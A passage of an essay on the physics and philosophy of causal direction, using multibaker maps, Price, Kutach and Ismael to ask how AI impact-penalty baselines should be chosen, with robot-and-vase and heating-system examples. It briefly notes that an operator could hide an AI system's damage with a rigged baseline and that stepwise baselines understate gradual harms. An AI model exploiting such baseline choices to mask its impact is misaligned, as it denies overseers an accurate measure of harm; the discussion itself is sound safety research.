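Adlam (2023), in *The Temporal Asymmetry of Influence is Not Statistical*, argues that the direction of influence must be exact. If one device could carry a 0 or a 1 from noon to one o'clock, and another could carry it from one o'clock back to noon, someone could connect them, flip whatever comes back at noon, and use the result as the message to send. A message of 0 would then also have to be 1, which is a contradiction. If influence on the past were merely improbable, there would be some chance of building this loop with enough attempts. Since contradictions are impossible, Adlam concludes that something must rule the loop out absolutely.

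Under Adlam's alternative rule, the output of a process that runs forward in time can be the input only to another process that runs forward. People are such processes, because they take in memories and produce actions, so their actions can be inputs only to processes that also run forward.

The loop threatens Albert and Loewer's theory less than it seems to. Their theory assigns probabilities to complete histories, each of which obeys the laws from beginning to end. No such history contains a message that is both 0 and 1, so the probability of a contradiction is zero. A contradiction arises only if we assume that an agent could connect the two devices whatever else was true. Adlam mentions the alternative, in which accidents always prevent the connection.

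Adlam's other argument is stronger. If the asymmetry came from averaging over huge numbers of particles, we might expect it to weaken in experiments on single particles. But no experiment has clearly shown an influence on the past. Albert can again say that such influence would leave no record, but then he has to accept effects for which there could never be evidence.

### Recovering a causal graph

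Causal modelers usually assume the direction of the arrows in their models. Heitmann shows how to derive the arrows from the Mentaculus, using a textbook data set on 700 patients.

| | Recovered without the drug | Recovered with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| High blood pressure | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

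The drug seems to help patients overall but to harm them within each group. Which comparison is right depends on whether blood pressure affects who takes the drug or the drug affects blood pressure.

Suppose a doctor measured a patient's blood pressure as low, and the patient then took the drug and recovered. The branch point falls after the measurement, because the patient could have refused the drug until the last moment. The macrostate at that point therefore already includes low blood pressure. The effect of the drug on recovery is 234/270 − 81/87, or about −0.06. Its effect on blood pressure is 1 − 1 = 0, because the earlier reading is the same on both branches. In the other direction, low blood pressure raises the probability of taking the drug by about 0.52.

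Now suppose the patient took the drug first. The branch point comes before the blood pressure reading, and the macrostate does not determine that reading. The effect of the drug on recovery is now 289/350 − 273/350, or about +0.05. The drug does slight direct harm, but it also makes low blood pressure more likely, which more than offsets the harm.

If we draw an arrow wherever one event has a direct effect on another, we get the expected causal graph in each case. Every arrow points forward in time, so no chain of arrows can form a loop.

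This affects the baseline. If a medical agent gives the drug and the noop is to withhold it, the baseline probability of recovery is 93% in the first case and 78% in the second. The theory justifies the difference because its comparison world keeps every large-scale fact up to the branch point and leaves the rest open.

Heitmann took the tree's probabilities from the table rather than calculating them from physics, and the tree's shape relies on the judgement that a patient can change their mind at the last moment. Heitmann also accepts that the direction holds only for fairly small, local changes. If the supposed change is large enough, or the two events are close enough together, the branch point comes before the earlier event, which can then depend on the later one.

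If Wallace's conjecture holds, the present macrostate contains enough information to predict the large-scale future without any further history. But we can't tell from the theory which features of the macrostate matter for which predictions, so a designer who models only a few variables has to find that out from data.

### When the agent is a machine

All of this assumes that the agent could have done otherwise while the macrostate stayed the same. That is plausible for a patient whose decision depends on a few neurons, but much less so for a robot with an ordinary digital computer, because engineers design circuits so that small disturbances do not flip a bit. The Albert–Loewer literature deals mostly with human decisions, so what follows is an inference from its rules.

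Suppose M(t) includes the camera image and the contents of the robot's memory, and the program responds to that image with the command to lift. Then P(noop | M(t), PH) is close to zero. In the few histories where the robot stands still, the most likely reason is a hardware fault. The baseline would then describe the world after a malfunction, and a fault that stopped the arm might have other effects too.

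Heitmann's rule would instead move the branch point back to a time when standing still had a reasonable probability. For a robot with a fixed program, that time might be before the vase came into view or before a programmer finished the code. The comparison world could then lack the vase or contain a different robot.

The designer could leave the robot's memory out of M(t), so that the description no longer determines what the robot will do. But then, in most histories where the robot stands still, it would have a different program or a broken camera, and it might behave differently afterwards. The designer could instead let the robot choose some of its actions using a physical source of noise, which would give the noop a real probability at every step. A standard software random number generator would not be enough, because the contents of its memory determine the next number.

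A designer can also set the action to the noop and leave the program, the image and the vase unchanged. This gives a clean comparison, but the Mentaculus assigns probabilities only to lawful histories, and almost none of those have the program commanding a lift while the arm stays still.

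## Building forward causation in a reversible toy world

A causal model can cover actions that never occur in any lawful history, because each of its equations gives an output for every input. Even if a robot's program always commands a lift, the equation for the vase also gives the outcome for an arm that stays still. In *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) show how such a model can arise from laws that work equally well forward and backward in time. Their toy universe is simple enough to calculate exactly, so we can see what gives causation its direction there.

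The name "multibaker" comes from the baker's map, which stretches a square, cuts it and stacks the pieces, as a baker does with dough. In *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics*, Altaner and Vollmer (2012) extended such maps to imitate any random process in which a single system hops between states. Ebtekar and Hutter added interactions between systems, so that a memory has something to record and an agent has surroundings to act on.

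### Coarse states and hidden digits

Each system has a coarse state, such as a whole number, and a row of hidden digits that is endless in both directions. The coarse state identifies the system's cell, and the digits, read outwards from a divider, give its exact place within the cell. Each digit has m possible values. For example, with m = 10, a system in state 4 with the digits … 2 7 | 3 9 … is at the point (4.72…, 0.39…).

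At each event, one or more systems change, and others may influence them. An event has two stages:

1. The row of digits in one of the changing systems moves one place to the left. In the example, the 3 crosses the divider and the point becomes (4.372…, 0.9…).
2. A rule f turns the coarse state and the digit that has just crossed into a new coarse state and a new digit. The rule can depend on the coarse states of the influencing systems.

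The rule never sends two different combinations of state and digit to the same result, so anyone who knew all the digits could run the event backwards. Nothing in the laws is random, and the exact state at any time fixes the whole history.

The asymmetry comes from the starting condition. The coarse states can start in any way, but the digits must be independent of them and of one another, with every value equally likely. Each event then reads a digit that no earlier event has used, which works like rolling a fair m-sided die. Used digits accumulate to the left of the divider, where no later event reads them.

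Anyone who ignores the digits therefore sees coarse states that change at random. The probability of going from s to s′ is the number of digit values for which f takes s to s′, divided by m. These coarse states follow a causal graph, in which each new state depends only on the previous states of the systems involved in its event. The digits are the background conditions, and all the graph's arrows point away from the starting time.

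Ebtekar and Hutter also show how to build a map for almost any causal model of this kind. Reversibility imposes one condition, which is that for each new state, the probabilities of reaching it from all the old states must add up to 1. Suppose a vase has only two coarse states, whole and broken, and never mends. If a whole vase always shatters, both states lead to "broken" with probability 1, so the total is 2 rather than 1. The model needs many more broken states than whole ones. With one whole state and 999 arrangements of shards, the vase can shatter into each arrangement with probability 1/999, as long as each arrangement also has a 1/999 chance of becoming whole again.

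*The Causal Second Law* (Gyenis, 2026) proves a more general result of this type. Suppose almost every exact state in which a lit match lies among flammable material leads to a burned-down house. The laws don't shrink a set of exact states as it evolves, so "burned-down house" must cover at least as many exact states as "lit match among flammable material". If a lighter or a flamethrower would also burn the house down, "burned-down house" must cover more. However, Gyenis argues that this doesn't imply that causes come before their effects. The laws preserve the size of a set in both directions of time, so the same proof would work for a cause that came after its effect.

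### A walker and its memory

The main example in Ebtekar and Hutter's paper has two systems and m = 3. A walker starts at position 0 beside an empty memory, which holds the number 0. The walker takes two steps, which use the digits r₁ and r₂. Each digit is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 1/3.

1. The walker moves by r₁ − 1, so it steps back, stays put or steps forward.
2. The memory records the walker's position. It does this by "exclusive or", an operation on binary numbers that copies a number into an empty memory and erases it again if repeated.
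3. The walker moves by r₂ − 1.

The table shows one run, with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0. It also gives the Shannon entropy at each stage over all possible runs. This entropy, H = Σ p log₂(1/p), measures in bits how uncertain the coarse state is.

| | Walker | Memory | Walker's entropy | Entropy of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first step | +1 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
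| After the recording | +1 | +1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| After the second step | 0 | +1 | 2.197 | 3.170 |

After the first step, three positions are equally likely, so the entropy of the coarse state is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. After the second, the positions from −2 to +2 have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9, and the entropy is about 2.197 bits. The uncertainty was in the hidden digits from the start, and each step brings some of it into the coarse state.

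At the end, the memory has an entropy of 1.585 bits. The entropies of the walker and the memory add up to 3.782 bits, 0.612 more than their joint entropy. That difference is the information the memory still provides about the walker's position. This correlation has a common cause, the walker's position after the first step. Once that position is known, the memory doesn't help predict the final one.

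Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for these models, but they don't regard it as the source of the other asymmetries. By itself, the second law would allow two systems that never interact to become correlated, as long as their separate entropies rose enough to compensate. The causal graph rules this out, so Ebtekar and Hutter take causation as more fundamental than the growth of entropy, whereas Albert and Loewer start from the universe's low entropy.

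The graph also explains why there are records of the past but none of the future. Ebtekar and Hutter's definition requires a record to depend on the recorded event no matter what rules govern the system in which the event happens. The memory meets this requirement for the walker's position after the first step, even if the walker moves in leaps of a thousand. No memory could meet it for the second step, because a different rule for that step would make the memory wrong.

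### Running the walk backwards

To reverse a step, the walker moves by 1 − r, where r is the digit the step used. The reverse of the run above begins with the walker at 0 and +1 in the memory.

1. The walker moves to +1. This is the number in the memory, although the two systems have no contact during this step.
2. The memory compares itself with the walker and, since the numbers match, goes blank.
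3. The walker moves to 0, exactly where it started.

If the digits were fresh, the walker would match the memory only a third of the time, and after a match it would reach 0 only a third of the time. In the reversed story, both happen in every run. The digits are no longer independent of the coarse states, since the memory contains r₁ − 1 and the walker is at r₁ + r₂ − 2. For a walk of 100 steps, the chance that fresh digits would retrace the whole path is about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

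Suppose we put fresh digits into the final state and then run the events backwards. The walker takes two more random steps instead of returning to 0. By the original starting time, it could be anywhere from −4 to +4, and its entropy has risen further, to 2.745 bits. Ebtekar and Hutter compare this to trying to unstir a cup of coffee by moving the spoon in reverse. The arrows of the causal graph now point towards earlier times, because the independent digits are in the final state.

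The direction of causation therefore depends on when the digits are independent. Nothing else in the toy universe distinguishes past from future, and if we follow the laws back to times before the start, the arrows point into the past. Ebtekar and Hutter report that the starting distribution doesn't have to be perfectly uniform, only reasonably smooth, though the direction may be unclear for a while near the starting time.

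### Why only forward probabilities are local

Forward probabilities depend only on the rule for the event, because the digit is always fresh. Backward probabilities also depend on what happened before. For example, if the walker is at +1 after its second step, the probability that it was at 0 just before depends partly on how likely it was to be at 0 after its first step.

| Where the walker started | Chance that a walker at 0 steps to +1 | Chance that a walker now at +1 came from 0 |
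|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| +1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The rule for the second step is the same in every row. A walker that started at −1 can reach +1 only through 0. One that started at 0 could have come through 0 or +1, and one that started at +1 could have come through 0, +1 or +2. In every case, looking at the memory would show which position the walker came from.

This is why a designer's forward simulator of the belt needs to cover only the belt, the vase and whatever acts on them.

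Williams (2022), in *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal*, finds the same contrast in ordinary statistical mechanics. Almost any exact state of low entropy leads to higher entropy, even if the forces between particles are slightly different. A state that leads to lower entropy has to be matched to the exact laws. If the forces changed even a little, particles would leave their collisions at slightly different angles and the shards would never meet.

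An intervention would also stop a world like this from running in reverse. Williams argues that if someone opened an office window in a universe running in reverse, the disturbance would spread, as it did from the few displaced molecules in Elga's pan, until entropy was rising everywhere. The walker is a small-scale example. If someone moves it from 0 to +1 at the end of the run and then applies the reverse rules, it goes to +2, the memory changes to 3 instead of going blank, and the walker finishes at +1.

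Williams concludes that a reversed world either has no causal relations or is so foreign that our idea of causation is no guide to it. Ebtekar and Hutter would describe it as an ordinary causal world with its time coordinate running the other way. Williams thinks separating causal order from temporal order in this way gives up too much of what we mean by causation. A designer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the agent, the vase and the designer are all in a region where entropy rises in the same direction.

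### Interventions and closest worlds

We can use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of intervention to work out what would have happened in the run with r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 0 if the walker had been at 0 after its first step. We set the walker to 0 at that point and keep the digits the same. The memory then records 0 and the second step takes the walker to −1, while everything before the intervention stays the same.

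Ebtekar and Hutter get the same answer from a version of Lewis's closest-world theory. They measure the distance between two universes by the number of rules that differ, and break ties by the number of states that differ. Changing the first step requires altering one rule. If we also wanted to keep +1 in the memory and the walker's final position at 0, we would have to alter all three rules. The closest universe is therefore the one Pearl's intervention produces.

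This distance is quite unlike Lewis's own criteria, which favour a large region of exact match. *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) describes Pearl's method as very different from Lewis's, since Pearl modifies a mechanism directly instead of looking for the most similar world. The two methods agree here because Ebtekar and Hutter chose a distance that counts mechanisms.

The agreement also requires a condition that they leave implicit: the alternatives must share the actual starting state, digits included. If the starting state can vary, we don't have to alter any rule. A walker that started at −1 would reach 0 with the same digit, since −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and by this measure that universe is closer than the one with an altered rule, even though its past is different.

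Even then, the two methods can disagree, because the closest world may again be one where the robot never saw the vase. Suppose a monitor sounds an alarm if the arm's movement doesn't match the camera image. Pearl's method keeps the arm still by changing the arm's rule, so the alarm goes off and people respond to it. Changing the camera's rule so that the robot never sees the vase also alters only one rule, but the alarm stays silent. If that changes fewer states, the closest-world method uses it. Pearl's method therefore gives the designer a baseline where the robot sees the vase but the alarm goes off.

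The memory shows how an intervention differs from the lawful alternatives that Albert and Loewer consider. If the walker is at +1 and the memory starts empty, the memory records +1 whatever the digits are. In any lawful history where it records 0 instead, the walker was somewhere else or the memory didn't start empty. An intervention changes the record and leaves the walker where it was. In this respect, the memory resembles a robot whose program always responds to the same image in the same way.

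### The universe and its parts

The rules of the toy universe are its laws, so nobody inside it can replace one. Ebtekar and Hutter accept that a model of the entire universe therefore describes only correlations. The graph still shows how the probabilities of different states relate, but we can no longer use it to predict what would follow from an intervention.

Interventions make sense again for part of the universe. To someone who studies the memory and knows nothing about the walker, the number that reaches the memory is an outside influence that could have any value. If they ask what would happen if the memory contained +1, they are asking about a real possibility, in which that influence was +1. If the universe contains many copies of the memory, each with its own walker, all these possibilities may occur somewhere. Ebtekar and Hutter also sketch an evolutionary reason for agents to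 think in terms of interventions, but the argument here doesn't depend on it.

The walker could also be an experimenter who sets a dial. Whatever rules govern the rest of the universe, the experimenter can make the setting independent of everything in the dial's past, but nobody can guarantee that it will be independent of the dial's future, because later events may depend on it.

*Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions* (2018) similarly argues, from the physics of control, that causal interventions assume an agent acting on an open part of the world. To set a physical quantity to a chosen value, the agent first has to measure it and then act on the result.

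None of these works discusses impact measures, but the idea suggests that a designer could model the room as an open system and the robot as an outside influence on it. The room's rules then already cover the noop as one possible input. The designer only needs to know how the room would develop if something that did nothing took the robot's place, and doesn't have to find a lawful history in which this robot, with this program and this camera image, stands still.

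This deals with the main difficulty that a digital robot raised for the Albert–Loewer theory, but three others remain.

- A record of past runs could mislead the designer, since the runs in which the robot stood still are mostly runs without a vase. The designer needs either a model of the room or an experiment that sets the robot's action independently of what is in the room.
- Someone has to choose the boundary. If the robot's battery and motors count as part of the room, the baseline must include how they behave while idle. If they count as part of the outside influence, a drained battery isn't an effect on the room at all.
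- The boundary may leak. The toy universe allows long periods in which two systems don't interact, but a real robot constantly gives off heat and reflects light. Ebtekar and Hutter describe an unpublished version of their model in which influences spread at a fixed maximum speed, as they do in physics, and note that this makes it hard to isolate one system from another.

The leak may be small for a robot beside a belt, but it is likely to be much larger for an AI system that millions of people use. The surroundings of one conversation include people who have already talked to the same system, so it is less clear which influences an intervention should cut off.

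### How much carries over to real physics

Ebtekar and Hutter draw no firm conclusions about the real universe. Their model leaves out quantum mechanics and the expansion of space, and its most important property is built in by design. The moving row delivers a fresh digit to every event and carries the used one away for good. Gas molecules have no such arrangement, so two that have collided can interact again, directly or through other molecules, and traces of the earlier collision might then affect the outcome.

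The derivation requires the coarse description to be Markovian, which means that once the present coarse state is known, earlier coarse states add no information about the future. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) call it an open problem to determine when this is even approximately true of real systems. Chaotic motion or quantum effects might provide enough fresh randomness.

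The same paper uses this requirement to criticise explanations that assume only a typical exact state at the Big Bang. That assumption shows that entropy should rise from there, but it gives no reason to expect a further rise from later states. Those states have a low-entropy past, which makes them very untypical of their macrostates. Albert can reply that his probabilities cover whole histories, not single moments. But that reply requires showing that the coarse changes keep their usual statistics throughout those histories, a claim close to the Wallace conjecture that Heitmann relies on.

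*Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* asks whether an arrow that appears only in a coarse description is just a product of how we look at the world. In the toy universe, the answer is mixed. Someone who could see every digit would find no preferred direction in the laws, but could still notice that the digits were independent at one time and correlated with the coarse states later. The special starting condition doesn't depend on who is observing the universe.

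It is harder to say how anyone could confirm such a condition from inside. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments about memory, the Past Hypothesis and the second law easily become circular because they depend on one another. Our evidence about the early universe comes from records, which we can trust only by assuming something about their earlier state. Ebtekar and Hutter also acknowledge this problem. Their model shows that a certain kind of beginning is enough to produce forward causation, but it can't show that our universe began that way.

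Few researchers have taken the model further. The Australian National University's record of Ebtekar and Hutter's paper lists three citations. The nearest recent work, *Reconciling Causality and Non-Equilibrium Thermodynamics with Hamiltonian Causal Models* (Rancati, Welling and Locatello, 2026), starts from more realistic physics. It describes a system by its Hamiltonian, the function that gives the system's energy and determines how it moves. Each observed variable exchanges energy with a hidden heat bath, which serves the same role as the hidden digits. Interventions change the Hamiltonian, for instance by weakening the link between two variables, but never the equations of motion.

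This covers many familiar systems, including particles jostled by a surrounding fluid. But the direction of the arrows depends partly on the interventions available to an operator. When two variables share a term in the Hamiltonian, these interventions help determine which one influences the other. Rancati and colleagues include this dependence in the definition of a cause.

One of their experiments bears on how a designer should compare an agent's world with the baseline. They drove a chain of simulated oscillators to the same final setting in two ways, either smoothly or by overshooting and coming back. The end states did not differ detectably (the difference was −0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.012). But entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a process from a film of it played backwards, differed clearly, by −0.366. An impact penalty that compares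 only final states would likewise miss anything an agent did and then undid.

Rancati and colleagues leave counterfactuals for later work. To find out how a particular run would have gone under a different intervention, we would have to infer how the hidden baths behaved in the actual run and reuse that behaviour, which they note is not straightforward. A designer could use their framework to compare the range of histories that follow from acting with the range that follow from doing nothing. But it doesn't yet provide the single alternative history in which the agent did nothing and every chance event stayed the same.

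## Grounding the direction in what agents can control

A physical model can show how effects come to follow causes without explaining why the order matters to anyone. Price and Weslake think a good account has to explain both why causes usually come first and why it makes sense to act for the sake of the future but not the past. One way to explain both is to start from action. On this view, we hold the past fixed in counterfactuals because we use them to decide what to do.

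### Price's convention

In *A Neglected Route to Realism About Quantum Mechanics*, Huw Price illustrates the puzzle with a photon, a particle of light, that travels from a distant galaxy to a telescope on Earth. It passes through a polarising filter at each end of the journey. Most people would say that the photon's state as it nears Earth may depend on how the distant filter was set, perhaps millions of years ago. They would deny that it depends on the filter in the telescope, which the photon will reach microseconds later. Yet the physics of the photon is the same in both directions of time.

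Price traces the difference to how we evaluate counterfactuals. We suppose that someone had set a filter differently, hold everything before that moment fixed, and work out what follows. For the nearby filter, what we hold fixed includes the state of the approaching photon, so that state would stay the same whatever the physics was like.

Even if this is only a convention, Price argues that we can't choose to adopt the opposite one and start affecting yesterday. An agent deliberates by taking what it knows as given, adding one of its options and working out the consequences. It receives information before it decides and acts afterwards, and no agent can reverse this order in itself. Counterfactuals used for deliberation therefore have to hold fixed what the agent takes as given. So it is objectively true that we can't affect our past, but this truth is partly about our position in time.

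The convention may also seem too strong, because it makes backward causation impossible by definition. Price answers that deliberation only requires us to hold fixed the part of the past we have access to. Suppose a photon's state always matched the next filter it would meet. Nobody could break the match by checking the state early and then setting the telescope's filter differently, because the check would itself use a filter, and that would be the next one the photon met. Price would then say that the photon's state depends on the later setting. For vases and pedestrians, the two conventions give the same baseline, provided that any link between a present choice and the unseen past disappears once somebody controls the choice.

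Price, in *The practical arrow*, explains why control breaks such links. Suppose an angel sits on a Berliner's shoulder and predicts what she will do but never chooses anything. If she picks a certain doughnut, the angel can infer that she probably grew up in Berlin. But she can't pick the doughnut in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten her childhood. Someone who chose it for that reason would do so wherever they grew up, so the choice would no longer be evidence of a Berlin childhood. But if parents decide to raise a child in Berlin, the craving for doughnuts still follows. Deliberation comes before the action, so it disturbs the action's correlations with earlier events.

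The robot beside the belt fits this pattern, since its operator can't make the vase disappear by keeping the robot's arm still. An impact penalty is meant to guide choices, so the designer has a reason to think like the operator and treat the vase's presence as fixed.

### Influence that nobody can use

Kutach (2010), in *The Asymmetry of Influence*, argues that we may well influence the past, but never in a way anyone could use. He compares this to a boulder, which is mostly empty space but solid for practical purposes.

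Kutach defines influence through probabilities. A decision promotes an event if the event is more probable given the decision than given some alternative, once we describe the rest of the physical state fully enough for the laws to give an answer. The event can be earlier or later. For example, turning an oven to 220 °C promotes the existence of a loaf an hour from now. If the laws are deterministic in both directions, a different decision also implies a different past, so the same decision could promote a loaf an hour ago. Kutach gives several reasons why nobody can exploit this:

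- A route through the future adds nothing. Suppose the decision makes some later event likely, and that event implies something about the past. The laws connect the later event to the past only through the present, so the present state already implies the same thing.
- Nobody could find out that the method works. A test would need evidence about the earlier loaf that doesn't come through the state in which the agent decides, and there is no such evidence.
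- Some cases depend on a rigged alternative. We could take the actual past, remove the loaf, run the laws forward to the present and call the result "not turning on the oven". Turning it on would then raise the probability of the earlier loaf from 0 to 1.

Rigged alternatives matter to designers because a baseline is itself an alternative and can be rigged too. Kutach points out that the trick also works for the future. If "not turning on the oven" includes a faulty dial that lights it anyway, the decision seems to make no difference to the loaf. An operator could likewise hide the damage an AI system does by choosing a baseline in which the damage happens anyway. Kutach dismisses such alternatives because someone has picked them for the result they give. This rule is sensible, but it is a rule about how people should choose comparisons, not a consequence of the laws of physics.

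*Causal asymmetry*, a handout on a chapter of a book by Kutach, describes an experiment that would test the main claim. Each agent receives a description of an event and a random instruction either to make it happen or to prevent it, with a huge reward for success. The event might be eating a slice of pizza in the next three hours, or having eaten one in the previous three. Kutach predicts that agents told to make the event happen will sometimes outscore those told to prevent it if the event is in the future, but that the two groups will score about the same if it is in the past. The agents can be as simple as thermostats, so a designer could also run the test on AI systems.

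The random instruction depends on a vast number of microscopic details, which could match an independently chosen past event only through a bizarre coincidence. Systems almost never develop through such coincidences towards the future. Kutach calls this future-typicality and holds that it would exist even without agents.

### Interventions without a built-in direction

Jenann Ismael, in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*, asks how much of causation's direction remains if we define causes by interventions and leave agents out. The mathematics of interventions works the same in both directions of time. We usually set a variable, cut its links to the past and look for later effects, but we could equally cut its links to the future and look for earlier ones. Judea Pearl concluded that the direction comes from how an investigator divides the variables into those set from outside the model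 and those determined within it.

*How do causes depend on us* (Ismael, 2015) had taken a similar position. It compared the direction of causation to simultaneity in relativity, which is well defined only relative to a frame of reference. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* calls this view incomplete. On Albert's account, large-scale records keep the past fixed, and Ismael argues that they do so no matter who intervenes.

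Ismael also uses interventions to deal with cases like Frisch's pianist, whose choice of ending was evidence of what she had already played. An intervention breaks the choice's connection to its past, so the choice is no longer evidence. But this reply works only if interventions are defined as breaking connections to the past, and that definition already includes the direction. If they broke connections to the future instead, the pianist's choice would again be evidence of what she had played, unless some other record already settled it. Physics can explain the direction without relying on the definition only where such records exist.

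### Competing designs

Natural selection could explain why agents think in terms of interventions. In the post *Time's arrow greater than decision theory*, Ebtekar imagines creatures whose genes encode a deterministic algorithm. At first the algorithms are simple, such as "always do A" or "always do B", and selection favours whichever does better. In a complex environment, no creature could store the best response to every situation, so a successful algorithm might instead simulate an agent that responds to the current situation with A, do the same for B, and output the action with the better results. The algorithm was always going to reject the other action, which never happens, but it had to consider that action in order to reject it.

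The alternative can also be something that another design actually does. Suppose a factory has 100 robots that lift whatever they see and 100 that stand still, and it puts a vase on a belt in front of each one. The robots that stand still let their vases break, though none of them malfunctions. "If the lifting robot had stood still" then describes what happens with the other design in the same situation. The past is the same because both designs face the same test, and only their responses differ. This interpretation of the post offers another way around the problem that a digital robot posed for Albert and Loewer's theory.

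The essay *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* applies similar reasoning to the people who build AI systems. A designer about to deploy a system can imagine replacing its code with any other code and treat the future of the world as a function of that choice. In doing so, the designer has already drawn a boundary around the code and held everything outside it fixed.

The essay sketches a proof that the best code would then act as if it followed causal decision theory, which rates each action by the results of intervening to take it. If two programs differ only in that one follows this theory in more situations, that program takes the actions with the best expected results in those extra situations, so deploying it also has better expected results. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs, that computation is unlimited and that the designer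 cares only about the consequences of deployment. The essay acknowledges that these assumptions are all unrealistic.

The boundary fails if, for example, the code is public. People can then read it, predict what the system will do and prepare. They would have prepared differently for a different program, so the two designs would not face the same situation. Ebtekar also warns that selection may work against causal reasoners in cases like this.

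A reader of the essay objected that the argument is circular, because judging which decision theory performs better already requires a way to evaluate decisions. This objection applies less to the evolutionary version, which only describes which creatures leave more descendants, but that version's implications for AI systems are less clear. Ebtekar asks whether training could play the role of selection for a system too powerful to face selective pressure, and leaves the question open.

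### Whose standpoint a baseline takes

The essay on deployment stresses that the designer's choice of code is a different decision from any the AI faces, and that it happens at a different time. If counterfactuals are for making decisions, a baseline should depend on who is deciding. The works discussed here don't draw this conclusion about impact penalties, but an example makes it easy to see.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating in a block of flats. When its designers switch it on in January, the night temperature is 19 °C. Starting in February, the system lowers the setting by one degree on the first day of every month. If it did nothing, the setting would stay where it was. In mid-March, a tenant moves in. By mid-May, the temperature is 15 °C.

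| Standpoint | When the alternative begins | Temperature in the alternative | Impact in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, choosing its latest action | Start of May | 16 °C | 1 degree |
| The designers, choosing whether to deploy it | January | 19 °C | 4 degrees |
| The tenant, since moving in | Middle of March | 17 °C | 2 degrees |

The AI's standpoint gives the stepwise inaction baseline, and the change measured from it is never more than one degree, however cold the building gets. The designers' standpoint gives the initial inaction baseline, and the measured change is the full four degrees.

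These standpoints would still differ even with better information. Ismael (2024), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, gives the example of two chess players who both see the whole board. White treats White's moves as choices and Black's moves as events to predict, while Black does the opposite. In the same way, the AI's action in May is a choice for the AI, but in January its designers can only predict it.

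A standpoint also changes over time. In the 2015 paper, Ismael notes that events an agent could once have altered become part of its fixed past. The designers might decide in mid-April whether to install an update, but by then the building is already at 16 °C. A baseline that starts from that decision leaves out the three degrees the tenants have lost.

The tenant's standpoint is harder to define. A counterfactual that helped her decide whether to sign the lease or buy a heater would vary her actions, not the AI's. The table takes only the starting date from her. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* argues that to respect someone's freedom, an AI has to consider what would happen if that person acted differently, which isn't a counterfactual about the AI's own decisions. A penalty meant to protect the tenant's freedom would therefore need to vary both her actions and the AI's.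 It would compare what she could achieve by her own choices in the world with the AI's actions and in the world without them.

### Why the standpoints agree about direction

The AI, the designers and the tenant disagree about when the alternative begins, but all of them hold earlier events fixed and let later ones vary. To find a disagreement about direction, we have to imagine creatures in a part of the universe where entropy increases towards what we call the past. Kutach compares this disagreement to one between people on opposite sides of the Earth about which way is down.

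Realists about causal direction say that the standpoints agree because the physical asymmetry was there first. *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation* compares agents to turbines in a dam. A turbine's physics explains why it turns with the current, but turbines exist because there is a current to exploit. Similarly, a fox has an advantage if it can tell from a hole in the ground that a rodent is probably nearby, and holes carry such information only because the universe had a low-entropy past.

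The same reasoning applies to machines. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a causal agent as a physical system that has sensors, actuators, a memory and a learning system, and runs on a low-entropy source of energy. A robot could fit this description, just as a person could. *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022) attributes causation largely to the perspective of deliberating agents, but it still traces that perspective to the increase of entropy.

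Price accepts that our orientation in time probably depends on thermodynamics, but argues that physics alone can't explain why control breaks correlations with the past. Physical correlations provide evidence in both directions, so only the agent's position before the action can explain the difference. This seems right, but it explains only half of the asymmetry. Control is useful because it leaves correlations with the future intact. For example, parents who interfere with where a child grows up can still expect the craving for doughnuts to follow. Future-typicality makes this possible because it ensures that processes behave in familiar ways after almost any small change. Agents could control nothing without this physical asymmetry, so their standpoint can't replace it.

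### What purpose still has to justify

In the 2015 paper, Ismael separates what makes a causal claim true from why people find it useful. Human purposes explain why we have the concept of a cause, but they aren't part of what a particular causal claim says. The same distinction applies to baselines. Once the designer has chosen the action to vary and the date, it is a fact that the building would have been at 19 °C if the system had done nothing since January, even if the manufacturer would prefer a baseline of 16 °C because it would mean a smaller penalty.

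But the manufacturer can ask about May instead of January, and physics doesn't determine which date to use. Fernandes argues that when we use a method to evaluate counterfactuals, we need a reason to care about its answers beyond their agreement with intuition. A landlord deciding whether the system was a mistake has a reason to start in January. A tenant who wants compensation for a cold flat may instead need to start from the date she moved in.

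Designers should judge a training penalty by what the system does over its whole deployment, because they choose the penalty together with the rest of the system. The AI's standpoint looks natural because the AI decides what to do at each step, but that standpoint gave the agent at the red light no reason to brake.

This doesn't mean that the penalty should use the designers' baseline. An agent with that baseline put the rescued vase back on the belt. The designers can use their standpoint to identify which consequences to examine, then test which penalty produces the best ones. To judge which are best, they have to say what they want. In the block of flats, they would have to decide whether the lower temperature is a side effect of the system or the reason they installed it.

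## Deciding how the alternative history comes about

Suppose the designers of the heating system choose January as the start of the alternative history. They still have to decide why the system does nothing in it. They might have cancelled the project, or the system might have failed to start, and either event would have consequences unrelated to the temperature. The penalty will count those consequences as part of the system's impact.

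A designer can produce the alternative in four ways. The table applies them to the robot beside the belt.

| Method | How the robot comes to stand still | Breach of natural law? | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace matter and run the laws on | Its arm is suddenly somewhere else | Yes | Anyone watching sees the arm jump |
| Intervene on the action | The program commands a lift, but the model sets the action to "stand still" | Yes, if the model includes the robot's wiring | The logs show a command that had no effect |
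| Condition on a chance event | Random noise blocks the signal that starts the robot | No | People find a robot that failed to start |
| Rewind | History returns to a time when standing still was likely, then runs on | No | Whatever led the robot to stand still, such as an empty belt |

### A cloud from nowhere

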